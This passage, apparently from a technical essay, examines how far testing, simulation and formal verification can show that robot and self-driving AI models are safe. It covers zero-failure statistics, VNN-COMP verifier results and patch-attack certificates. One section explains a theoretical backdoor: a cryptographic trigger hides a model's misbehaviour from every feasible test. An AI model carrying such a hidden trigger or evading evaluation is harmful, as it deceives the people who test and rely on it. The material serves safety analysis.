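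An attacker also makes rare failures matter more. Engineers might tolerate a failure in a scene that arises by chance once in a billion junctions, but they can't rely on that figure if somebody can create the scene with a printed sign.

### What a search can prove

A single failure shows that the model can fail in that way, provided the simulator is accurate or the failure also occurs on a real machine. Engineers can replay the failure, look for its cause and check whether a repair works.

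The number of failures a search finds is not a failure rate. Kanwal and colleagues write that GR00T-N1.6's success rate "dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%", but only the choice of tests changed, not the model. Neither figure predicts how often the arm would drop things in a kitchen. Even the random scenes put one of only seven objects at an arbitrary place on a table, whereas the objects in a real kitchen are more varied and are not placed at random.

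A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose a program runs 10,000 left turns, varying the pedestrian's timing, her clothes and the height of the sun, and the vehicle stops every time. If the model fails when a parked van hides her until the last moment, none of those tests could have revealed it. Adding vans to the search would help with vans. It would still leave the program choosing scenes by their scores, whatever their frequency on the road. The bound $\varepsilon$ that engineers need refers to situations drawn from the domain $D$ in which the vehicle will operate, while a search draws them from some other distribution $Q$, and

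$$\Pr_{x \sim Q}[\,M(x) \text{ violates } S\,] = 0 \quad \text{does not imply} \quad \Pr_{x \sim D}[\,M(x) \text{ violates } S\,] \le \varepsilon$$

To estimate the second probability directly, engineers have to sample their tests from the conditions of real use, including junctions where failure is unlikely.

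## How much can testing prove?

Suppose engineers can draw left turns at random from the conditions of real use, and the vehicle completes $n$ of them without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the turns are independent, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The engineers can't learn $p$ exactly, but they can rule out any rate that would rarely produce a clean record. By convention, "rarely" means less than 5% of the time, which gives 95% confidence. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so

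$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean turns, the engineers can claim a failure rate below about 1%. To claim a rate below one in 1,000, they need

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

clean turns. If one turn fails along the way, they need about 4,740 in total. If they retrain the model because of that failure, the count starts again, since the earlier turns tested a different model.

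Showing that the system meets the target suggested earlier for the left turn, one failure in ten million, would take about 30 million turns without a failure. A car that made 100 left turns a day would need about 820 years.

### Failure rates too low to measure

Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operating life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby convert this to about one failure per billion flight hours. To show that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby give a lower figure, about 115,000 years, because they ask only for even odds that the next billion hours will be free of failure. With 1,000 copies running in parallel, reaching 95% confidence would still take about 340 years.

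*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes this argument about life-critical software and examines two apparent ways around it. The first is to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, but Butler and Finelli found that this would still take too much testing. The second is to run several separately written programs and multiply their failure rates. This requires the programs to fail independently, which no feasible experiment could confirm at such low rates, because testers would have to wait for joint failures that almost never happen.

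Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what a rational person should believe after a clean test. Let $\lambda$ be the failure rate per hour, and suppose that every value of $\lambda$ seems equally plausible at the start. After $t_0$ clean hours, the probability of another $t$ clean hours is

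$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0\, e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

The first factor in the integral is the chance of surviving $t$ hours at rate $\lambda$, and the rest is the updated belief about $\lambda$. If $t$ equals $t_0$, the integral is one half, which explains the even odds. If $t$ is ten times $t_0$, it is one in eleven. Anyone who is confident of extreme reliability after a feasible test must therefore have been fairly confident beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini considered other grounds for such confidence, including experience with similar products and the quality of the development process, and judged that these also fell far short.

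Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND Corporation. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no worse. They estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. To measure the fleet's death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

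More common harms are easier to measure. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same calculation gives 3.9 million miles. But engineers can infer the death rate from the injury rate only if the ratio of deaths to injuries is the same for the machine as for human drivers, and it may differ for a machine that makes unusual mistakes.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain how evidence for an aircraft's safety can build up in stages. In the first year only a few aircraft fly, so engineers might need confidence in safe operation for just 100,000 hours. If they already have confidence in the design, a failure-free test supports a prediction about ten times as long as the test, so 10,000 hours are enough. The first year of failure-free service then supports a prediction about the second, and so on. Engineers can't make the same tenfold prediction for an opaque model, because they don't understand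 its design. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, criticises the staged approach when it rests on tests and accumulated experience alone. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that it needs prior confidence.

### When the tests are not a fair sample

Even the modest claim of one failure in 1,000 depends on conditions that are hard to meet. Bloomfield and Rushby list several. Testers must choose the tests at random from the operational profile, meaning the situations the system will face and how often it will face each. Their equipment must reproduce the real environment, and they must judge every outcome correctly. They must also rule out changes over time, such as faults that appear only after weeks of continuous running.

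Test trials can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 turns consist of 30 at each of 100 junctions, and the outcome depends entirely on the junction, perhaps on whether a tree hides the sign. The engineers then have only 100 independent trials and can only claim a failure rate below 3%.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), a single-author preprint from Johns Hopkins University, examines how wrong an estimate can be when a danger is much rarer in the tests than in use. One of its examples is a car whose tests included hardly any snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region.

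Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of a dangerous input, or trigger, in the tests and $\delta$ its probability in use. Let $L$ be the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and all others, with loss measured from 0 (no harm) to 1 (a crash, say). Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the risk in use from $m$ random tests has a worst-case expected error of at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

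Suppose snow appears in one test in 10,000 ($\varepsilon = 0.0001$) and on half of the owner's trips ($\delta = 0.5$), and a dangerous model always crashes in it ($L = 1$). After 1,000 tests the bound is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{4} \times 0.9999^{1000} = 0.125 \times 0.905 \approx 0.11$$

An expected error of 0.11 would swamp any attempt to show a risk of one in 1,000.

The proof compares two models that behave identically except in snow. One drives correctly in snow and has a risk of 0. The other always crashes in snow, so its risk for this owner is 0.5. The chance that none of the 1,000 tests includes snow is 0.905, and in that case both models produce the same test record, so the engineers cannot tell from it which one they tested.

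Srivastava then calls a model "safe" if the estimate is below 0.25 and "dangerous" otherwise, so a wrong verdict means the estimate is off by at least 0.25. If the two models are equally likely and the record is the same for both, any rule will give the wrong verdict half the time. The average error over the two models is therefore at least 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.905, or about 0.11, and the error for the worse of the two is at least that large.

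This bound is lower than it needs to be. With identical records, the distances from an estimate to 0 and to 0.5 add up to at least 0.5, so the average error is at least 0.25, not 0.125. Using 0.25 doubles the bound to about 0.23.

More tests help. With 30,000, snow will probably appear at least once, and Srivastava's bound falls to 0.006. But the proof assumes that only two models are possible and $\delta$ is fixed, so a single crash in snow settles the question. After such a crash, real engineers would still have to find out how often their customers drive in snow.

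Engineers who suspect that snow causes failures can test in it. The theorem covers only tests drawn at random, so in practice it applies to dangers that nobody has thought to list. It also assumes that the two models behave identically except when the trigger is present. A real model may get gradually worse as snow builds up, which would give some warning. Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst-case models and that typical trained models need not resemble them.

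Something close to the two-model case does occur, though. In *LIBERO-MOR*, π0.5 and TBD-VLA did equally well under mild motion blur, but only π0.5's performance collapsed under strong blur.

### Scattered triggers and secret ones

A tester who chooses each input in the light of earlier results, as in search-based testing, might hope to do better than one who draws inputs at random. Srivastava has a second theorem for this case. It uses a random-looking function to scatter the triggers across all possible inputs, so that no result gives a hint about where the next trigger is. Each new test then has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of hitting one, however cleverly the tester chooses it, and the worst-case expected error is at least

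$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}\,(1 - m\varepsilon)$$

With the numbers from the snow example, the bound is only 0.00002, because scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in the tests. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a good search would leave an error of 0.11. Failures of real robot models also seem to cluster, and a search can exploit the clusters. Kanwal and colleagues found evidence of this when a simple predictor raised their hit rate.

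Srivastava uses cryptography to construct triggers that are rare in every feasible test but common in use. The result concerns sabotage rather than accidents. The model's input is a pair of strings, $x$ and $\pi$, and the model misbehaves only if $f_s(\pi) = x$, where $f_s$ is a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Someone who holds the key can compute a matching $\pi$ for any $x$, so every input in use can be a trigger. For random test inputs of 128 bits, the chance of a match is $2^{-128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. No tester with realistic computing power could distinguish this model from a safe one.

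The statistical theorem for random tests holds however much computing power the tester has. The cryptographic theorem depends on limits to computing power, and on the standard but unproven assumption that such functions exist. It also requires that the tester cannot compute $f_s$, a condition Srivastava calls essential. A tester who could compute it would pick any $\pi$, calculate $x$ and submit the pair. A long secret password built into the model would create much the same gap more simply. In both cases, someone has to insert the trigger deliberately, so the theorem does not show how often ordinary training produces one.

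### A theorem about looking inside

Srivastava's last main theorem concerns testers with white-box access who use a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internals and predicts whether a trigger is active. The probe's quality is $\gamma$, its accuracy on triggers plus its accuracy on other inputs, minus one. A probe that is right 90% of the time on both has $\gamma = 0.8$. According to the theorem, the tester can estimate the risk in use to within $\varepsilon_R$, with a probability of at most $\eta$ of missing by more, from

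$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2 \varepsilon_R^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from the tests and as many again from real use. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and both $\varepsilon_R$ and $\eta$ at 0.05, $m$ is about 62,000. The rarity of triggers in the tests no longer appears in the formula.

That would be a large gain if it held, but the theorem requires samples from real use, which engineers lack before release. If they had such samples and could observe the loss on each one, they could average the losses. A standard inequality shows that 738 samples would give the same accuracy without a probe.

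The proof also contains a mistake. A probe that catches half of the triggers and never raises a false alarm has $\gamma = 0.5$. Every input it flags is a trigger, and the average loss on the flagged inputs is already correct. Srivastava's correction formula divides that average by $\gamma$, which turns a loss of 1 into an impossible loss of 2. A revised formula could probably fix this, but someone would have to derive the number of samples again. For now, the preprint does not establish how much a probe would help.

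### Comparing two models with few trials

Robot laboratories rarely run thousands of real trials, because somebody has to reset the objects after each one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number at 10 to 60 for each setting. With so few trials, researchers often ask the easier question of whether a new model is better than an old one.

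A conventional test fixes the number of trials in advance. Researchers who keep checking the results early, and stop as soon as the new model seems ahead, are more likely to mistake luck for a real improvement. Snyder and colleagues designed a sequential test called STEP that allows early stopping while limiting this risk. The evaluator sets a maximum number of trials and an overall false-alarm rate, say 5%, and STEP spreads that 5% evenly over the trials. After each pair of runs, the evaluator checks whether the gap between the models is large enough to stop.

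In one comparison on a real two-armed robot, an early version of a towel-folding model succeeded in 56% of 50 runs and a later version in 92%. The sequential test STEP would have separated them after 19 to 23 runs each, depending on the maximum number of runs allowed. A smaller gap is much harder to confirm. OpenVLA put a carrot on a plate in 76 of 100 runs, and an older model called Octo did so in 68. The margin of error on that eight-point difference is about twelve points, and none of the sequential tests could establish which model was better. Snyder and colleagues calculated that, if those were the true rates, confirming the difference would require allowing up to 500 runs per model.

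Researchers can also get more from each run by recording how far the robot got. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced a method called N-SCORE that accepts partial credit. The evidence $X$ that the new model is better starts at 1, and each pair of runs changes it by

$$X_{n+1} = X_n\,\big[\,1 + \xi_n\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\,\big]$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the new and old models' scores between 0 and 1. The factor $\xi$, also between 0 and 1, works like the stake in a bet, and the method must set it before the runs take place. With a stake of 0.5, a pair in which the new model succeeds and the old one fails multiplies the evidence by 1.5. Eight such pairs in a row bring it to 25.6.

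The evaluator stops when $X$ reaches 20. If the new model is no better, $X$ does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check $X$ after every pair without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%.

On a simulated task of putting away fruit, N-SCORE distinguished two models after 10 runs each, while STEP, which used only success or failure, needed 40. Partial credit cut the total from 2,000 planned runs to 598 over five simulated tasks, and from 500 to 286 over five tasks on real robots. One task in each group was still undecided at the run limit.

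Both methods assume that the trials are independent and run under the same conditions throughout. The winner in the laboratory is the winner in use only if the conditions are similar. Partial credit measures progress, so a robot that knocks over a cup while putting away the fruit can still get full marks unless the scoring penalises such mistakes.

A faster comparison also does not help to establish that failures are rare. If two vehicles each complete 1,000 turns without failing, their scores never differ and the measure of evidence stays at 1. Each vehicle's failure rate could still be as high as three in 1,000.

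### Adding simulated trials

Simulated runs are cheap, but a simulator may be too easy or too hard. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this with a small number of runs carried out both in reality and in simulation. In the simplest version, the estimate of average real performance is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(Y_i - f_i)$$

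The first term is the average score in $N$ additional simulations. The second is the average gap between the real score $Y$ and the simulated score $f$ in the $n$ paired runs. Suppose the additional simulations average 0.70, and real scores in the paired runs are 0.08 lower than simulated ones on average. The estimate is then 0.62. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, and the version used here has a confidence interval that is valid for small samples.

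Badithela and colleagues used a real robot arm and about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items, along with 3D models of the same objects. For a model trained from scratch to move a tomato, real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach that width than real trials alone would have. For a fine-tuned version of π0, with a correlation of 0.59, it needed over 20% fewer.

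The gain disappeared when they changed the test slightly. They had started π0's runs with the object in one of four positions. When they left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and simulation no longer narrowed the interval at all. A short calculation shows why correlation matters so much. If real and simulated scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, then

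$$\text{Var}(Y - f) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

This variance is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only if $\rho$ is above one half. Below that, the correction adds more uncertainty than the simulations remove. Even with a higher $\rho$, the number of paired runs limits how narrow the interval can get. When Badithela and colleagues increased the simulated runs for π0 to 50,000, reusing objects, the interval stopped narrowing after about 5,000.

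The guarantee assumes that the paired and additional test scenes come from the same distribution as the conditions of interest. In the experiment, the additional objects came from a different collection, which Badithela and colleagues filtered to resemble the real ones. They also treated the 120 objects as a stand-in for everything the robot might have to pick up. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which presents a system called MetaFine, applies the same correction to simulated scenes built with 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique for reconstructing a scene from photographs. It is a separate work from the N-SCORE paper with the same main title.

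### Simulators that learn from video

Building a simulator by hand takes months, and soft objects and people are hard to model. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team used a video generator instead. They fine-tuned Veo 2 on robot recordings so that it predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's planned movements. The robot model uses the predicted images to plan its next movements, and the cycle repeats without a real robot. People then watch each eight-second episode and judge whether the robot succeeded.

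The team compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a VLA on five tasks. The video simulator ranked the versions accurately in familiar scenes but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. The team also used an image editor to add coloured cloths, soft toys and unfamiliar objects to the scenes, then built matching scenes in the laboratory. For the best version, the simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar target objects would reduce success most and soft toys least. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, though it covers only a few kinds of change. All the versions did badly when handling unfamiliar objects, so there was little difference between them for the simulator to rank.

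A developer can use a simulator that overstates failure rates to choose between two versions, as long as it overstates both equally. But an engineer who needs the actual failure rate can't rely on it, because every estimate is too high. Like the robot model, the video generator is an opaque model trained on broad data, and it may be least accurate in the same scenes. Badithela and colleagues suggest measuring how well video-based simulators match real runs, which would show whether the group's correction could work with these simulators.

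Pairing simulated runs with real ones can correct an average, but it is a weak check on rare events. Suppose a simulator shows ten million safe left turns, and 3,000 paired real turns agree with it every time. By the zero-failure bound, the simulator could still be wrong about one turn in 1,000. Without another reason to trust the simulator, engineers can't claim a lower failure rate than that for the real vehicle.

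## Can the model be verified mathematically?

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. For example, school algebra is enough to prove that $x^2 + 1$ is positive for every real number $x$, although there are infinitely many. Neural network verification aims to prove that every input in a given set produces an output in a permitted set. For the left turn, such a proof could replace the 30 million test turns.

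Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, state the problem as a search for a counterexample. Let $N$ be the network, $P$ a condition on its input and $Q$ a description of the outputs that engineers want to rule out. A program called a verifier must determine whether

$$\exists x:\; P(x) \wedge Q(N(x))$$

which means that some input satisfying $P$ leads to an output satisfying $Q$. If no such input exists, the network behaves correctly on every input that $P$ covers. At the junction, $P$ would cover every image with a pedestrian on the crossing, and $Q$ every command that moves the vehicle onto it.

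### Passing a range through a network

Many networks use a simple nonlinear function called ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Take a tiny network with one input and two ReLU units,

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

and suppose its output must never exceed 1.5. One of the two terms is always zero, so $f(x)$ is just the size of $x$ without its sign. The output lies between 0 and 1, and the requirement holds.

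Nobody can spot such patterns by eye in a network with thousands of units, so verifiers use bound propagation, which passes a whole range of inputs through the network. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. The proof fails because the upper bound, 2, is more than 1.5.

An output of 2 would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at once, but interval arithmetic ignores that both terms depend on the same $x$. The computed range can therefore be too wide, but it always contains the true outputs. As a result, the method never certifies a false property, though it often fails to prove a true one. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns of "severe overapproximations" but judges that such methods work well in practice.

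A tighter method bounds each term by a straight line in $x$ instead of by a number. Between −1 and 1, ReLU never rises above the line joining its two end points, so

$$\text{ReLU}(x) \le \frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad \text{ReLU}(-x) \le \frac{1-x}{2}, \qquad f(x) \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1$$

The $x$ cancels, which gives the exact upper limit and proves the requirement. In larger networks some slack usually remains.

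Verifiers can remove the slack by splitting the problem into cases. If $x$ is at least 0, the first term is $x$ and the second is 0, so the output lies between 0 and 1. The output has the same bounds when $x$ is negative. Each case needs no approximation, but every unit whose input could have either sign doubles the number of cases. With 300 such units there are $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Good verifiers examine only a tiny fraction of them, because bounds often settle many cases at once.

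### Why no method is fast on every network

Corsi and colleagues note that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete in general. This means that no known method stays fast on every large network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Verifying a ReLU network can be hard because the network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Solving the puzzle means making each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds, such as "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, $\text{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ is 1 when that clause fails and 0 when it holds. For $x$ from 0 to 1, $x - \text{ReLU}(2x-1)$ is zero only at the two ends, so it can rule out values that are neither true nor false. With enough of these units, a network has an input that produces a chosen output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve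 every such puzzle quickly.

Transformers are no easier to verify in the worst case. The network that encodes the puzzle needs only one hidden layer, and a transformer block with ReLU units contains such a layer. Ignoring normalisation, the block computes that network if its attention weights are set so that attention contributes nothing.

This result concerns the hardest cases and does not predict how long a particular proof will take. VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, includes 100 of these encoded puzzles with up to 100 variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four verifiers solved all of them.

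### What attention adds

Attention also makes bounds looser, because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. If two factors both equal $x$, with $x$ between −1 and 1, their product lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1 because it treats the factors as independent.

Softmax causes a similar loss. Suppose an attention layer mixes the vectors of two image patches, and each patch's score lies between −1 and 1. Softmax turns the scores into two weights, each between 0.12 and 0.88, that add up to 1. If both patches hold the value 10, the mixture is exactly 10, but a method that bounds the weights separately puts it between 2.4 and 17.6. Better relaxations narrow this range, but each layer starts from the previous layer's ranges, and a VLA has dozens of layers.

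The networks in VNN-COMP's vision-transformer benchmark had to be shrunk to make them manageable. They have two or three layers, a simpler kind of normalisation than usual, and 68,000 to 76,000 weights. They classify about 60% of small images correctly. The task was to prove that a network's answer stays the same when every colour value changes by at most one level out of 255.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

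The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 13 verifiers and 24 benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports seven verifiers and 16 benchmarks for the previous year. α,β-CROWN, a program that combines linear bounds with case splitting, won both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks (94%) by finding either a proof or a counterexample. The table gives its results on seven benchmarks.

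| Task of the network | Weights | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small images (vision transformer) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor objects, camera moved | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small images, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
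| Artificial road images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

OpenVLA has 7 billion weights, about 50 times as many as VGG-16 and over 90,000 times as many as the larger vision transformer, but the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a model is to verify. α,β-CROWN completed every proof about VGG-16, which takes images of the same size as OpenVLA's. However, VGG-16 has no attention layers, and the benchmark contains only 18 tasks, some of which alter a single pixel.

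The size of the input set also matters. In the moved-camera benchmark, the camera shifts by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. In *VLATest*, Wang and colleagues tested VLAs with the camera moved by up to 5 centimetres, 5,000 times as far.

The traffic-sign results are the most relevant to driving and among the worst. The three networks classify between 82% and 96% of German test signs correctly. No verifier could prove in any of the 45 tasks that small changes to the pixels would leave the answer the same, and α,β-CROWN found a change that altered the answer in 36 of them.

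The extended track had one benchmark labelled multimodal, with 50 tasks. Both verifiers that scored on it refuted all 50. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of the network, so the result is weak evidence about multimodal models in general.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One of the best networks of this kind classifies 83.5% of a standard set of small images correctly. When every colour value may change by up to two levels, its answer is provably correct for 66.0% of the images. A separate network, trained for changes of up to eight levels, classifies 57.2% correctly and is provably correct for 35.5%. Even for these networks, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 proofs within the limit of 1,000 seconds each.

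### Mistakes in the verifiers

A proof can be wrong if the program that produced it has a bug. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, another well-placed program, gave 94. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. For instance, most of the 955 penalties for Agate, a new program, probably came from a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples.

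Wrong proofs can also go unnoticed. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. But the benchmark excludes most tasks with known counterexamples, so it is a poor test of whether such proofs are correct. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

The second-place verifier, Vibecheck, received none, although its two developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. That is encouraging, but a clean record on 3,373 tasks is still only evidence from testing. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually output proofs that a separate, simpler program can check.

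Rounding also complicates verification, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while a computer rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues found that a counterexample very close to the limit can count as valid or invalid depending on how the software runs the network. When the last digits of a hosted model's outputs vary with server load, engineers would have to prove the property with enough margin to cover the variation.

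### Two certificates that avoid analysing the whole model

According to Corsi and colleagues, all existing verifiers are limited to networks far smaller than modern foundation models. Two research groups have published certificates for robots with VLAs, but neither group analysed the VLA itself. The certificates prove much narrower properties than "the robot is safe".

In *CertVLA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) deal with an attacker who places a printed patch in the robot's view. They assume that the patch fits inside a square of known size in each camera image, but it can be anywhere in the image and have any design. They prepare a set of masks, each blanking out part of the image, so that at least one must cover the patch completely.

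The software first runs the VLA with a single mask $i$ and records the resulting movement $\hat A$. It then adds each mask in turn as a second mask and runs the VLA again. If the movement hardly changes whichever second mask it adds, the robot carries out $\hat A$. One of those second masks, $j^*$, must have hidden the patch, so the VLA's output in that run, $A_{i,j^*}$, is exactly what it would have been without an attack. The theorem states that

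$$d(A_{i,j^*}, \hat A) \le \tau\,(Q_{i,j^*} + \epsilon)$$

Here $d$ is the average difference between the two movements, $Q$ measures how much that pair of masks normally changes the movement, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lu and colleagues set the tolerance $\tau$ from recorded attack-free runs, so that the method wrongly rejects at most a chosen share of new ones.

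The certificate therefore shows that the patch barely influenced the movement, but not that the movement was right. If the VLA would have driven onto the crossing without the patch, the certified movement may do so too. The comparison also uses an image with two areas blanked out, and one of them might hide the pedestrian. To guarantee that the robot completes its task, Lu and colleagues have to assume that the VLA succeeds with such areas blanked out.

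Another gap is that $d$ is an average, so it can stay small even when one quantity changes a lot. If a movement consists of ten steps with seven quantities each, the largest possible change to one quantity in one step adds at most 1/70 to the distance. The method also requires many runs of the VLA. With 36 masks (an illustrative number), each certified decision takes between 38 and 1,333 runs.

Corsi and colleagues divide the robot's software into two networks. The large one, which can be a VLA, processes the images and instruction and outputs a short list of numbers $z$, each between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units combines $z$ with simple sensor readings $s$, such as distances from a laser scanner, and chooses the action. Only the small network needs verifying. The property has the form

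$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; S(s,z) \notin Y_{\text{unsafe}} \quad \text{for every } z \in [-1,1]^{k}$$

where $S$ is the small network, $k$ is the number of values in $z$, and $R$ might contain all readings with an obstacle just ahead. $Y_{\text{unsafe}}$ would then contain the command to move forward. Because the property must hold for every possible $z$, it holds even if the VLA hallucinates.

Their verifier divides the small network's inputs into a region it certifies and a region where it gives no guarantee. With a stated probability, at most a small share $\rho$ of the certified region contains unsafe decisions. The bound on how often the robot violates the property also depends on how often it encounters each input. In an invented example where $\rho$ is one in 1,000 and the robot's inputs are spread evenly, violations are at most about one in 1,000. If some inputs arise 50 times as often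 as an even spread would imply, the bound rises to one in 20.

Outside the certified region, a runtime check replaces unsafe actions. With that check, Corsi and colleagues recorded no violations in three simulated settings. They also ran one of the trained systems on a real wheeled robot. The experiments used navigation tasks and a fixed list of actions, so it is unclear whether such a small network could control an arm with seven joints.

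The proof also depends on what the sensor can detect. The indoor robot's scanner had 11 rays covering 180 degrees. If they were evenly spaced, neighbouring rays would be 94 centimetres apart at a distance of three metres, far enough for a person to stand between them. Engineers can fix this with a better scanner, but a scanner cannot detect whether a traffic light is red or whether somebody on the kerb is about to cross.

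### A pedestrian has no definition in pixels

Even an instant, error-free verifier would need the condition $P$. As with the operational design domain, no formula identifies the images that $P$ should cover. If engineers had a formula for images of pedestrians on a crossing, they could use it to detect pedestrians and would not need the network for that.

Most image benchmarks in VNN-COMP avoid the difficulty by starting from a photograph with a known label and allowing each colour value to change slightly. For one photograph of the size OpenVLA uses, a change of at most one level up or down permits

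$$3^{150{,}528} \approx 10^{71{,}820}$$

different images. A proof would cover them all, which no test could do. They would also all look the same to a person, and a photograph of the same pedestrian one step further on would almost certainly not be among them. Yet that is the image the vehicle receives a moment later.

Mavridou and colleagues propose using a language model to make written requirements precise. Their example requirement is that a rover following a path must eventually reach a traffic cone. The language model generates several exact readings of this requirement, and the engineer rejects the wrong ones by looking at example scenarios. Software then translates the chosen reading into temporal logic. The resulting formula is unambiguous about timing, but it still contains the conditions "on path" and "cone encountered", and the caption-matching model CLIP has to determine whether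 they hold in a given image. A verifier could define these conditions by CLIP's score, but it would then have to analyse CLIP as well, and the proof would establish only that the model being verified agrees with CLIP.

### Proofs about generated images

Another substitute is a generative model that turns a few meaningful numbers into an image. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses a generator that draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. Its inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that vary the rest of the scene. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. $P$ can therefore be written as a range of distances in metres. This is the benchmark of artificial road images in the table, where α,β-CROWN proved 8 properties and refuted 12.

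The same idea allows proofs about a closed loop. In another benchmark, an aircraft uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. A generator produces the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers for other variation, and the controller turns the image into a steering command. Together, the generator and controller form one network with 203,000 weights and four inputs. The verifier must show that the network's output stays within a margin of a simple linear formula. α,β-CROWN settled all 60 tasks, proving 59 and finding a counterexample for the other.

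An invented example shows how engineers could use such a result. Let $e$ be the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and suppose that for every $e$ between −1 and 1 the steering moves the aircraft sideways by $-0.5e$, give or take 0.1. Its next distance $e'$ then satisfies

$$|e'| \le 0.5\,|e| + 0.1$$

An aircraft that starts within 1 metre of the line is within 0.6 metres after one step, 0.4 after two and 0.3 after three, so it never leaves the range that the proof covers. This result requires the linear formula, which describes how the correction depends on the position. If engineers knew only that the correction lies between −0.6 and 0.6, they would have to allow for a distance of 1.6 metres after one step. The same loss of information spoiled the interval proof for the tiny network.

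These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. Five numbers cannot describe every road, and if the generator never produces a pedestrian under an umbrella, the proofs do not cover that case. A generator may also produce images that no camera would record, so some counterexamples may never occur in practice.

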